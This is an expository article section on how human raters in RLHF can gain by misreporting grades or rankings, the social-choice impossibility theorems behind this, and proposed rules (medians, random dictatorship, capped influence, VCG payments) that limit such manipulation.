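With honest grades, B wins under both the mean and the median, and B is the response that Rater 3 likes least. The table shows what happens if Rater 3 raises A's grade from 5 to 10.

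| | Honest grades | Mean | Median | Grades after the misreport | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0, 5 | 5 | 5 | 10, 0, 10 | 6.67 | 10 |
| B | 7, 10, 0 | 5.67 | 7 | 7, 10, 0 | 5.67 | 7 |
| C | 0, 4, 10 | 4.67 | 4 | 0, 4, 10 | 4.67 | 4 |

A now wins under both rules. Rater 3 gets a response worth 5 instead of 0, and Rater 1 gains 3 points, but Rater 2 loses 10. The winner's total true value falls from 17 to 15.

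Any grade above 7 is enough under either rule, so Rater 3 doesn't need to give a 10. Because a grade of 9 would preserve Rater 3's true order of C, A, B, a developer who checked these grades against Rater 3's honest choices between pairs would find no contradiction.

The median doesn't prevent this because the other two raters gave A a 10 and a 0, so A's median is whatever Rater 3 reports. Rater 1 controls B's median in the same way and could also make A win by lowering B's grade from 7 to 0. In a large group, one rater can move a median only as far as the next rater's grade, which is usually close, so the median protects a large group much better than a panel of three.

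If the developer uses the grades as rewards instead of picking a winner, the misreport still works, but less completely. When training uses the means with $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that gives all three responses equally often, the misreport raises A's share from 27 to 67 percent and Rater 3's expected utility from 3.3 to 4.2. When training uses the medians, the misreport raises Rater 3's expected utility from 1.0 to 4.8.

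### Why graded scales invite exaggeration

Under the mean, a rater can work out which way to exaggerate without knowing anyone else's grades. If a policy comes from the usual training formula with reward $r$, then a small increase in the reward of response $y$ changes rater $i$'s expected utility at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, U_i(\pi)}{\partial\, r(y)} \;=\; \frac{\pi(y)}{\beta}\,\big(u_i(y) - U_i(\pi)\big)$$

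A rater gains by raising the grade of any response they value more than the policy's average response, and by lowering the grade of any response they value less. Raising the grade of a better response moves the average value the rater gets from the policy toward that response's value but never past it, so the rater has no reason to stop before 10. The best report therefore consists of 10s and 0s, and a rater can choose it with only a rough idea of how good the model's usual response is.

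Each of the three raters has a reason to do this. With honest grades, Rater 3 has an expected utility of 3.3 and gains by raising A from 5 to 10. Rater 1 expects 6.4 and gains by raising B from 7 to 10. Rater 2 expects 6.1 and gains by lowering C from 4 to 0. If all three make these changes at once, A and B both total 20 and C totals 10. B loses its lead, and the developer receives only the highest and lowest of the eleven grades offered.

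Coarser scales leave less room for exaggeration. If the only labels are "slightly better" and "much better", Rater 3, who slightly prefers A to B, can report that A is "much better". A's least-squares score then rises from 0 to 1/9, and B's falls from 2/9 to 1/9. The exaggeration ties A with B but does not put A ahead.

### Manipulating votes

Plain votes prevent raters from exaggerating how strongly they prefer a response, but raters can still gain by misstating the order of their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with pointing out that the Borda ranking behind standard RLHF can give raters a reason to misreport. A rater can help their favorite response by ranking its main competitor below responses they like less.

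In the earlier group, three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The Bradley-Terry fit puts B first, with a Borda score of 0.63 against A's 0.57. If one of the first three reports A, C, B instead, A and B tie at 0.57. If two of them do so, A wins by 0.57 to 0.50. In both cases, the raters still report their true preference between A and B.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that RLHF becomes strategyproof in one limiting case, where raters choose without randomness and can misstate the direction of a preference but not its strength. In that limit, training approaches voting on issues one at a time. This result can't extend to every pool of competing responses, because the five raters also report only directions and can still gain by misreporting.

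Raters can also manipulate maximal lotteries. In the three raters' vote cycle, each response gets a third of the probability, which gives Rater 1 an average value of 5.67. If Rater 1 reports B, A, C instead of A, B, C, then B beats both rivals and always wins, which gives Rater 1 a value of 7. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) analyzes the same cycle. A rater gains by swapping their top two responses if they value the middle one more than the average of the best and the worst. Rater 3 values the middle response at exactly that average and would gain nothing from the swap, while Rater 2 would lose. In this case, Rater 1's misreport also raises the group's total true value, from an average of 15.3 to 17.

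### Why no reasonable rule removes the incentive

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that this problem isn't peculiar to a few badly chosen rules. Their theorem covers rules that take rankings from voters, who may hold any ranking, and pick one winner without using chance. As Gibbard (1977) restates it in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, every such rule has at least one of three defects:

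- Some voter can gain by misreporting in some situation.
- One voter is a dictator, who always gets their first choice among the possible outcomes.
- No more than two outcomes are possible, however people vote.

Asking for grades instead of rankings doesn't prevent strategic rating if the rule still picks a single winner without using chance. Suppose the rule picks B when Rater 3 grades C, A and B at 10, 5 and 0, but picks A when the grades are 10, 9 and 0. A rater whose true grades are 10, 5 and 0 will grade A at 9, because they prefer A to B. If the two results are swapped, a rater whose true grades are 10, 9 and 0 will grade A at 5. A strategyproof rule must therefore pick the same winner whenever a rater's grades change but their order doesn't. Such a rule depends only on rankings, so the theorem applies to it.

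Gibbard examined in 1977 whether lotteries can do better. By his definition, a rule is strategyproof only if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever utilities lie behind their ranking. Two simple rules meet this condition. One draws a ballot at random and chooses its top alternative. The other draws two alternatives at random and chooses between them by majority vote. The second rule is strategyproof because misstating a preference between two alternatives can only help the one the voter likes less.

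Gibbard proves that every strategyproof rule for rankings is a random mixture of rules that depend on only one voter's ranking and rules that can choose only between two fixed alternatives. He calls these rules unattractive. If there are at least three alternatives and the rule must never choose an alternative that everybody ranks below some other, only random dictatorship remains, in which each voter has a fixed chance of deciding alone.

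When a rater swaps two neighbors in a ranking, a strategyproof rule may shift probability only between those two. With the three raters, both of Gibbard's example rules give A, B and C a third of the probability each, as the maximal lottery does. If Rater 1 swaps A and B, both rules move A's third to B and leave C's third alone, so Rater 1's expected utility falls from 5.67 to 4.67. Rater 1 gains from the swap under the maximal lottery because it moves C's third to B as well, which a strategyproof rule can't do.

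### Reported utilities don't escape

In an unpublished 1980 paper, Aanund Hylland extended Gibbard's result for lotteries to rules that can set the probabilities using how strongly raters feel. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) states the theorem and gives a simpler proof. The theorem assumes at least three alternatives, raters who each have a single favorite but may otherwise have any utilities, and a rule that chooses an alternative whenever it is everyone's favorite. Under these assumptions, the only strategyproof rules are random dictatorships, which use only each rater's top choice from the grades.

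One step of the proof shows why a rule that gives raters no reason to lie cannot choose a compromise. Suppose one rater's favorite is A and another's is B. The second rater values B at 1 and A at $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is tiny. If this rater claimed that A was their favorite, the two would agree and the rule would choose A for certain. Reporting honestly must therefore give them an expected value of at least $1-\eta$, or they would do better by lying. As $\eta$ shrinks toward zero, the rule has to put all the probability on A and B, leaving none for a third response that might suit both raters fairly well.

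According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), Hylland and Shasikanta Nandeibam showed that even when raters can be indifferent between options, the only reasonable strategyproof rules are weak versions of random dictatorship.

The proof relies on arbitrarily small differences in utility, so Dutta and colleagues also consider raters whose utilities, measured from 0 to 1, come in steps of size $\eta$. They describe a strategyproof rule for two raters with different favorites and the same second choice. If both value that second choice at 0.5 or more, the rule can give it a probability of up to $\eta/(1+\eta)$, which is about 9 percent for steps of 0.1 and 1 percent for steps of 0.01. They prove that such departures from random dictatorship vanish as the steps shrink. The steps must also match the raters' actual utilities, because a form that accepts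 only whole numbers doesn't stop raters from having finer preferences that make a misreport worthwhile.

Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) reach a similar conclusion in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*. If a rule based on reported utilities satisfies a continuity condition and gives nobody a reason to misreport, it can use only the order of the utilities. This holds even if raters' preferences come from a narrower set.

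### Rules that output a whole ranking

A reward model orders all the responses instead of choosing one, but *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) shows that a similar impossibility generally holds for rankings. In that paper, a rule takes a ranking from each voter and returns a single ranking, and each voter wants the result to disagree with their own ranking on as few pairs as possible. The rule must treat all voters alike, and if everyone prefers one alternative to another, the result must put it higher. No strategyproof rule meets these conditions when there are at least five alternatives and an even number of voters, or four alternatives and a number of voters divisible by four.

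Lederer found the proof by having a computer search small cases, and a proof checker verified the result. With three alternatives, some rules do satisfy all the conditions, including the Kemeny rule with suitable tie-breaking. The Kemeny rule returns the ranking with the fewest total disagreements with the voters' rankings.

The paper also measures how much a voter can gain by misreporting. It scores a result by the number of pairs of alternatives that the result puts in the same order as the voter's true ranking, then divides the score after the best misreport by the score after an honest report. With ten alternatives, this ratio can be at least 35 under the Kemeny rule. Under Borda's rule it has no limit, because a voter whose honest report leads to a score of zero can still gain by misreporting. A rule that orders alternatives by the worst rank any voter gives them keeps the ratio to at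 most 8. But these figures count every pair equally, while a rater who cares about a trained policy mostly cares about the top of the ranking.

Returning a shortlist and choosing from it later doesn't help much either. In *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility*, Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026) study rules that respect unanimous agreement on the best shortlist. If there are at least four alternatives and voters expect each shortlisted item to have the same chance of being chosen, every such strategyproof rule picks one or two voters at random and shortlists only their favorites.

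### Majority winners and cycles

Majority voting would be strategyproof if majorities never cycled. Suppose the number of raters is odd and X beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote. A rater who prefers Y to X already voted for Y over X and Y still lost, so no misreport by this rater can make Y the majority winner.

Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, prove that choosing the majority winner is strategyproof as long as the reports always produce one. They also show that if the rule must handle a larger, sufficiently connected set of reports, including some without a majority winner, only random dictatorships are both strategyproof and able to choose any response with certainty.

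Todd and Volić found a majority winner in nearly all the political elections they examined, so raters whose preferences resemble those of voters may rarely have an existing cycle to exploit. But a rater can also create a cycle by misreporting, and whether the rater gains from this depends on how the rule handles the cycle.

A weaker requirement is that a rule be strategyproof only for raters with certain utilities. Lederer's 2025 paper shows that, with three responses, a rule that always chooses the majority winner when there is one can meet this requirement for raters whose utilities are evenly spaced, like Rater 3's 10, 5 and 0. With four or more responses, no such rule is strategyproof, even if all raters assign the same utility to their first choice, the same utility to their second choice, and so on.

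Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, get a more positive result by weakening the definition of strategyproofness. They count a misreport as successful only if it would benefit every voter with the same true ranking, whatever their utilities. A rule that chooses the majority winner when there is one, and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all the alternatives, meets this definition. Rater 1's swap doesn't count against it, because someone with the same ranking but a middle grade of 4 would lose by swapping. In practice, the rule still gives Rater 1 a reason to swap, since Rater 1 knows that B is worth 7.

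### How much one rater can cost the others

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply these ideas to RLHF. In their model, each response has known features, such as length or politeness, and a rater's utility is a weighted sum of them. Each of $k$ raters sees a fixed set of response pairs and makes one choice per pair, following the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer estimates each rater's weights from those choices and looks for the policy with the highest average utility. A strategic rater answers as if they had different weights.

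Raters can't state how strongly they feel, but they can appear to care more by choosing the same response more consistently than they honestly would.

The researchers show how much damage strategic rating can do to an existing method that maximizes welfare. Their example, with illustrative numbers filled in, has ten raters and two responses, P and Q. Nine raters value P at 0.11 each and Q at 0. The tenth values Q at 0.01 and P at 0. Q also has a lot of a third feature, perhaps bullet points, that nobody cares about. The tenth rater pretends to care about bullet points as much as the model allows, so Q appears to be worth slightly more to that rater than P is to the other nine together. The method then switches from P to Q. Total true utility falls from 0.99 to 0.01, and the strategic rater gains only 0.01.

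This worst case occurs only if nine raters' combined preferences are no stronger than what one person may claim. If the developer rescaled every rater's utilities to the same range, the tenth rater could no longer outweigh the others in this example, but rescaling would also remove honest differences in how much raters care.

Raters can also manipulate a method that maximizes the utility of the worst-off rater. In another of the paper's examples, P gives two raters a utility of 0.5 each, while Q gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.375. The method chooses P. If the first rater pretends that P is worth nothing to them, the method chooses Q, and that rater gains 0.25 while the other loses 0.125.

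Requiring a method to be strategyproof can also reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. Their proof turns the training method into a voting rule, which is strategyproof if the training method is. The proof uses a single prompt and gives each response its own feature, so that raters can have any preferences. Each rater values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1 and everything else at close to 0.

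By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a method that doesn't use chance must then either have a dictator or have only two possible outcomes. If there is a dictator, everyone else might rank the dictator's favorite last and share a first choice that is the dictator's second. The method can then choose a response worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to the others, an average of about $1/k$, even though the shared first choice is worth almost 1 to everyone. If only two outcomes are possible, the result can be even worse, because all the raters might value both at almost nothing.

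In the proof for methods that use chance, each rater has a different favorite, but all share the same second choice, which is worth almost 1 to each of them. A random dictatorship always picks somebody's favorite, so it never picks that second choice, and its average utility is about $1/k$. Rules that choose between fixed pairs don't help, because with enough possible responses the pairs rarely include the shared second choice.

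The proof does not cover some rules that Gibbard's theorem allows. For example, a developer could pick a rater at random and choose between that rater's top two responses with equal probability. This rule is strategyproof and would choose the shared response half the time. But if each rater had two private favorites and ranked the shared response third, this rule would also achieve only about $1/k$.

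The bound of one third describes the worst case. For the three raters, a random ballot gives the same even lottery as before, which achieves 90 percent of the best possible welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median-based algorithm that, under further assumptions, also avoids the worst of this trade-off.

### Which assumptions hold in training

The theorems assume that raters could have any preferences. In practice, responses share features, and most raters probably agree that correct answers are better than incorrect ones. A narrower range of preferences can make some rules strategyproof, but the developer has to know that raters' preferences fall within it.

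The argument also assumes that raters care what the trained model does. Many paid raters will never use the model and may care more about finishing quickly or keeping the job. The assumption fits better in the role Coyne calls authority, but giving raters a say in how a system behaves also gives them a reason to rate strategically.

A rater's influence depends on how many others judge the same responses. In an average of 1,000 grades on a 10-point scale, one person can change the result by at most 0.01. But developers often collect only a few judgments per pair, and a reward model may apply what it learns from them to many similar prompts. Raters can also coordinate, and a rule that prevents manipulation by one rater may not prevent it by a group.

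Manipulation also takes effort, because voters usually have to learn what others prefer and then work out which misreport would help (Lederer 2026). This is an obstacle under Borda's rule, where a rater needs to know which rival threatens their favorite. It matters much less under average grades, where a rater needs almost no information to give 10s to better-than-usual responses and 0s to the rest.

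### Do real raters act strategically?

These results show what raters could gain by misreporting, but not how often they try. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labelers might misreport to promote narratives they favor, but they offer proofs rather than observations of labelers. Direct evidence would have to show that raters changed their answers in order to change the model, and ordinary rating data seldom show why a rater gave a particular answer.

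The quality problems that developers report don't show whether raters are strategic, because poor data suggest carelessness or misunderstanding, and a strategic rater's data might look excellent. Coyne quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic's researchers banned a small number of raters for "very poor quality data" but did not filter the rest by how far they agreed with others.

Extreme grades, like those in the *IntelliAsk* pilot, are also ambiguous, because raters may be exaggerating or may find the middle of the scale hard to use.

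The harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied are similarly hard to interpret. The less consistent raters gave lower ratings on average, as people who wanted a more permissive model would. But such people would have reason to rate harmful prompts low every time, so inconsistency suggests carelessness or uncertain opinions more than strategy. Filtering out inconsistent raters could even give strategic raters more influence, because their consistent ratings would be kept.

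To look for strategic behavior, a developer could tell randomly chosen raters that their average grades will decide how a model behaves, and tell the others that their grades will not affect any model. If the first group gave many more 0s and 10s to the same responses, they would probably be exaggerating, although some might just be taking the task more seriously. Asking both groups to grade some responses twice would help distinguish deliberate exaggeration from careless answers.

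## Rules that limit the gain from misreporting

No reasonable rule makes honest grading the best strategy for every rater, whatever their preferences. A developer can still use a rule that makes honesty best for raters with certain aims or preferences, limit how far any rater can move the result, or make raters pay for influence. Most of these options lose some of the information that grades provide about the strength of raters' preferences.

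### What a median protects against

Suppose the final grade for a response is the median of three raters' grades, and two raters have already graded it. If the third grade lies between the other two, it becomes the median. If it lies outside them, the median is whichever of the two is closer to it. Either way, the third rater could not have brought the median closer to that grade by reporting a different one. A rater who wants the final grade to be as close as possible to their honest opinion therefore can't do better than report that opinion. The same argument works for any odd number of raters, with the two middle grades of the other raters in place of the two grades here.

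Taking the mean lets a rater gain by misreporting. If a rater thinks a response deserves a 5 and the two others give it a 0 and a 2, an honest report produces a mean of 2.33. Reporting a 10 raises the mean to 4, which is closer to 5. The median would be 2 in both cases.

A rater who only wanted A to get a fair grade would leave the grade at 5, but Rater 3 raises it to make A beat B. Under the median, a judge who cares about the accuracy of one grade, such as a wine expert, does best by grading honestly. In training, though, grades help decide which responses the model will produce, and raters who care about that have the same reason to misreport as Rater 3.

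### Taking the median feature by feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues recover some of this protection by taking medians of the weights that raters place on features of responses, instead of medians of their grades. Their algorithm is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It has four steps:

1. For each rater, find the weights that make the rater's choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry model.
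2. Around each estimate, mark out a confidence set, which contains all the weights that remain plausible given those choices.
3. Pick one plausible set of weights for each rater and take the median for each feature separately. Considering every possible pick gives a whole set of plausible medians.
4. Value each policy by the plausible median that is least favorable to it, and choose the policy with the highest value.

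The main assumption is that a policy can set the average amount of each feature independently of the others, so the achievable combinations form a box (a hyperrectangle, in the paper's terms). If the developer also knew everyone's weights exactly, the best policy would maximize every feature with a positive median weight and minimize every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of the median would matter, so with an odd number of raters the method would amount to a majority vote on each feature. A rater who wants more of a feature already counts in favor of it, so claiming a larger weight wouldn't change the sign of the median, and claiming a negative weight could only hurt the rater. The rater who pretended to care about bullet points would achieve nothing, because the median weight on them would still be zero.

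With estimated weights, the method is only approximately strategyproof. A rater who slightly likes a feature may happen to make choices that suggest a slight dislike, and can reduce this risk by pretending to like it more. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, rater $i$ gains no more than

$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

from misreporting. Here $k$ is the number of raters, $n$ is the number of comparisons each of them makes, $d$ is the number of features and $c$ is a constant. The number $\kappa_i$ is large when rater $i$'s comparisons reveal little about the features on which policies differ. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the bound.

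A second bound limits how far the policy's welfare falls short of the best possible:

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; c\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

The number $\kappa^*$ is similar to $\kappa_i$, but it concerns only the best policy and uses the rater whose comparisons cover that policy worst. Adding raters shrinks the first term and increases the second. If the number of raters doubles, each must make about four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

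The first term rests on a lemma that the median of the raters' weights approaches their mean as the number of raters grows. This is true for symmetric distributions, but the lemma covers a much wider class, and it is false for skewed ones. Suppose a model can vary its use of jokes, lists and links, each on a scale from −1 to 1. A third of the raters strongly dislike jokes, with a weight of −3, and mildly like the other two features, with a weight of 1 each. Another third feel this way about lists, and the rest about links. The median weight on every feature is 1, so the policy sets all three features to 1, and each rater gets a utility of −3 + 1 + 1 = −1. Setting all three to −1 would give each rater a utility of 1. Even though every rater is honest, the method chooses a policy they all like less than its opposite, and adding more raters in the same proportions doesn't change this.

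The three raters' cycle violates the method's main assumption. If each response is its own feature, a policy can't produce A more often without producing B or C less often, so the achievable policies don't form a box. With the raters' grades as weights, the method picks B, and Rater 3 can make A win as before. The guarantee is more relevant to broad traits that a model can vary separately, such as formality and the use of examples, than to a choice among a few complete answers.

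### Voting on each query

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* finds a larger family of strategyproof rules by changing what raters decide. In its model, a query is a prompt with two candidate responses, and the trained model chooses between them. Each rater votes +1 for the first response or −1 for the second. A rule $f$ turns the votes into a number from −1 to 1, and the model picks the first response with probability $(1+f)/2$. If rater $i$ values the first response more than the second by $g_i$, then the rater's expected gain compared with a coin toss is

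$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[f\cdot g_i\big]$$

where the average is over the queries the model will face. Suppose the rule is monotone, meaning that an extra vote for a response never makes the model less likely to pick it. An honest vote then gives the rater the best achievable result on that query. Because a vote affects only its own query, honesty is also best overall. The size of $g_i$ matters to the rater but never enters the rule, so there is nothing to exaggerate.

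Majority rule is one member of this family. Another averages the votes, so that the model picks each response with probability equal to the share of raters who prefer it. This amounts to a random dictatorship, in which a randomly drawn rater decides each query. The paper assumes that utilities are linear in fixed features and proves that a single model can then give each rater the expected utility they would get from this lottery, either exactly or as closely as the developer wants.

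Ordinary training on pooled comparisons produces such a model if raters always choose the response they prefer, each rater supplies the same share of the labels on every query, and the training queries have the same mix as those the model later faces. When the Bradley-Terry loss is at its minimum, the responses the model picks have the same average features as those the raters picked. If utilities are linear in these features, the averages determine every rater's expected utility.

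The five raters could gain by misreporting plain votes because the model gave a single response from the whole pool. A false vote between B and C could therefore help A win. Here, the model only chooses between two responses that someone else supplies, so a query about B and C can only lead to B or C. A chatbot composes its own answer, so the case of the five raters describes it better.

The result also depends on raters choosing without randomness. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry formula sometimes picks the response they like less. Always picking the one they prefer would make the model favor it more. The paper proves that, with such noisy labels, a rater always gains by exaggerating more, so no report is optimal. Developers could reduce this problem by asking raters to always choose the response they prefer, however slightly, but the labels would then contain even less information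 about how strong each preference is.

For the three raters, suppose the model faces A against B, B against C and C against A equally often. Each vote splits two to one in the direction of the loop, so $f = 1/3$ for the first response in each pair. Writing $\phi$ for a response's features, the three queries contribute

$$\tfrac13(\phi_A-\phi_B)+\tfrac13(\phi_B-\phi_C)+\tfrac13(\phi_C-\phi_A)=0$$

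The contributions cancel, so the fitted model chooses at random on every query. No rater loses anything compared with following the votes literally. Rater 1, for example, values A over B by 3 points and B over C by 7, but C below A by 10, and these also add up to zero. Majority rule gives the same result. A model that always chose the response with the higher average grade would achieve an average grade of 5.44, whereas voting achieves only the 5.11 expected from random choices.

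The loss can be much larger. Suppose one of ten raters prefers P to Q by 10 points, and the other nine prefer Q to P by half a point each. P is worth 5.5 points more in total, but a random dictatorship picks it only one time in ten, so it does worse than a coin toss. The paper proves that the worst-case loss under any random dictatorship has no limit when welfare is measured against random choices.

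To estimate the loss in practice, the researchers fitted a linear utility function to each person's choices in four datasets. The table shows what share of the best possible improvement over random choices a random dictatorship would lose. The last column gives the average gap between the shares of people on the majority and minority sides.

| What people chose between | Improvement lost | Average majority margin |
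|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Groups of people in trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss is smaller where people agree more, and it is not close to the worst case in any of the datasets. The figure for trolley problems is the least reliable. On held-out choices, the fitted utilities had an average log loss of 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 50 percent. Poor estimates can make people seem to disagree more than they do. The method also treats people who choose more consistently as if they cared more, which may not be true. The burden is at least spread fairly evenly. When choices were nearly free of randomness, welfare varied less between people under random dictatorship than under the other methods tested.

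### Sharing probability by level of support

When the model must produce one response from a pool, random dictatorship gives each response a probability equal to the share of raters who rank it first. It is strategyproof, but a developer who has only the vote totals for each pair of responses can't use it, because those totals don't determine how many raters rank each response first. For example, every pair ties if half the raters rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair also ties if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, but A is ranked first by half the raters in the first case and by none in the second.

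Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, approximate these shares from votes on pairs. Let $u(y)$ be the lowest share of votes that response $y$ gets against any rival. Everyone who ranks $y$ first votes for it in every pair, so $u(y)$ is at least as large as the share of raters who do. The method gives each response a probability proportional to this upper limit:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{u(y)}{\sum_z u(z)}$$

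In the three raters' cycle, each response gets only a third of the votes against the rival that beats it, so all three have the same probability. When 40 percent of raters rank the responses A, B, C, 35 percent rank them B, C, A, and 25 percent rank them C, A, B, the limits are exactly 40, 35 and 25 percent. The method therefore recovers the groups' sizes, unlike the maximal lottery. The match is worse when half the raters rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them in reverse. Every limit is then one half, so B gets a third of the probability even though nobody ranks it first.

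The method limits how much a group of raters with the same favorite can promote it by misreporting. Suppose a share $s$ of raters rank $y$ first. They already vote for $y$ in every pair, so they can't raise $u(y)$. They can lower the limits of other responses, but each of those keeps at least the share of honest raters who rank it first, and these shares add up to $1-s$. The probability of $y$ after any misreport is therefore at most

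$$\frac{u(y)}{u(y)+1-s} \;\le\; \frac{1+s}{2}$$

Kim and colleagues call this kind of guarantee population-bounded manipulability. The general limit on the right is weak because it would let a group of 10 percent raise its favorite to 55 percent. The limit on the left is often tighter. If the favorite gets half the votes against its strongest rival, the same group can't raise it above 36 percent.

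The guarantee doesn't make the method strategyproof, because it covers only the probability of a group's first choice. Rater 1 can't raise A's probability above one third, but can report B, A, C, which raises B's limit to two thirds and leaves the limits for A and C at one third. The policy then gives B half the probability and A and C a quarter each, and Rater 1's expected utility rises from 5.67 to 6. The same misreport brings a larger gain under the maximal lottery.

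Kim and colleagues tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. On average, a group that misreported gained 6.1 percentage points under a policy trained on a reward model, 1.2 points under Nash learning, and about 0.1 points under a version of their method that favors well-supported films slightly more than the basic version does. This protection made the recommendations less popular, because the method spreads probability over many films, including some that most people like less. The basic version's recommendation beat a randomly chosen film in 60 percent of comparisons, compared with 78 percent for the reward-trained policy's.

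### A weaker guarantee for maximal lotteries

Maximal lotteries don't meet Kim and colleagues' condition for any useful limit, because a group of just over half the raters can guarantee that its favorite wins. They do give individual raters weaker protection when there is a majority winner.

Suppose the number of raters is odd, there are no ties, and X beats every other response. If one rater misreports, the new lottery by definition doesn't lose to X on average in the new votes. The rater's honest vote already favored every response they prefer to X, so each of these still loses to X by at least one vote. A response they like less than X also lost by at least one vote, but the misreport can shift the margin by two, so that response can now beat X by at most one vote. To avoid losing to X on average, the lottery must therefore be at least as likely to pick a response the rater likes less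 than X as one they like more.

This doesn't rule out a gain in expected utility. Suppose a different Rater 1 ranks the responses A, C, B and values them at 10, 4 and 0. C now beats both A and B, so the lottery always picks it. If this rater reports A, B, C, the votes form the familiar cycle, and each response gets a third of the probability. A is better than C by 6 points and B is worse by only 4, so the rater's expected utility rises from 4 to 4.67.

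The weaker guarantee suits raters who know only the order of their preferences and dislike even bets. It offers little protection against a rater who cares much more about one response than the others, and such a rater has the strongest reason to misreport.

### Capping one rater's effect

A developer can also accept some misreporting and limit its effect. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where each rater grades only a few of many items. An item may then have only one grade, so its mean and median both equal whatever that rater reports. The paper's algorithm, Mehestan, guarantees that one rater can change any item's score by at most $L$, a number the developer chooses. Ten raters working together can change it by at most $10L$.

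The Mehestan algorithm starts by rescaling each rater's grades to run from 0 to 1. This isn't enough to make them comparable, because one rater may have seen only good responses and another only bad ones. For responses that two raters have both graded, the algorithm compares the gaps each rater left between them to estimate how much to stretch each rater's scale. It then uses a similar method to estimate how far to shift each scale up or down. It combines the estimates from different pairs of raters using an average that limits the effect of extreme values, so that no single rater can distort other raters' scales very much.

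The last step combines the adjusted grades $g_i$ of each response into the score $z$ that minimizes

$$\frac{z^2}{2\lambda} + \sum_i |z-g_i|$$

The sum alone would give the median. The first term pulls the score toward zero, and $n$ grades can move it away from zero by at most $n\lambda$. If only one rater grades a response, its score can therefore be at most $\lambda$, however high the grade. Mehestan sets $\lambda = L/7$ because the earlier steps also use up part of the permitted effect.

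With only three raters, this protection removes most of the useful information. If their grades are on a scale from 0 to 1 and only the last step is applied, with $\lambda = 0.1$, all three responses score 0.1, because each has two grades above 0.1 and one below. Rater 3 can then raise A's grade from 0.5 to 1 without changing any score, but B's higher median has no effect either. To score B above A, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 0.5, which means an $L$ above 3.5. Since $L$ limits how far one rater can move a score, a value that large gives no protection when grades run only from 0 to 1.

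Allouah and colleagues prove that, when all raters share the same underlying preferences and differ only in how they use the scale, Mehestan recovers those preferences once each response has about

$$\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap in quality}}{\text{smallest gap in quality}}\right)^2$$

grades, provided that every two raters have graded at least two responses in common and distinguished between them. For four responses with qualities of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and $L = 0.1$, the formula gives 1,280 grades per response. This number is enough to guarantee success, but fewer may do. In simulations with 150 raters and 300 items, setting $L$ to 0.1 made the results only slightly worse when everyone was honest, and better when some raters submitted random grades. All the honest raters in these simulations had the same preferences, so the results don't show how the method handles real disagreement.

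A small cap on scores can also still allow a large effect on the trained model. Under the usual training formula, moving two scores by $L$ in opposite directions changes the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by a factor of $e^{2L/\beta}$. If $L$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, one rater could change this ratio more than sevenfold. Because the scores come from absolute grades, they can't form a cycle, but raters may still gain by exaggerating within the cap. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether their method gives raters a reason to be honest.

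### Charging raters for their influence

Payments can make honest reporting each rater's best strategy without making the decision worse. The best-known method, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, chooses the response with the highest total reported value and charges each rater for the loss their participation causes the others.

Suppose the three raters' grades are values in dollars. B has the highest total, \$17. Without Rater 1, the other two would choose C, which is worth \$14 to them, compared with \$10 for B, so Rater 1 pays the \$4 difference. Without Rater 2, the others would choose A, which is worth \$15 to them, compared with \$7 for B, so Rater 2 pays \$8. Rater 3 doesn't change the result and pays nothing. If Rater 3 exaggerates A's value to \$10, A wins, but Rater 3 has to pay the \$7 that the others lose. A is truly worth only \$5 to Rater 3, so the misreport leaves Rater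 3 \$2 worse off.

Reporting honestly is always best for a rater. The rater's true value for the chosen response, minus their payment, equals that true value plus the values everyone else reported for the response, minus an amount the rater can't affect. The rater therefore gains most when the mechanism chooses the response with the highest sum of their true value and the others' reported values, and an honest report leads it to do so. The majority cycle doesn't affect this because the mechanism doesn't use votes.

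In return, the developer needs raters who can state their preferences in money and are willing to pay. Here, Rater 2 would pay \$8 for a response worth \$10. The developer could offer everyone a fixed fee in advance, but would still need to know what the result would have been without each rater to calculate the payments. For a language model, that could mean retraining it once per rater. People with more money could also buy more influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that payments are often impractical in real applications, so they designed a method without them.

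### Adjusting raters' weights

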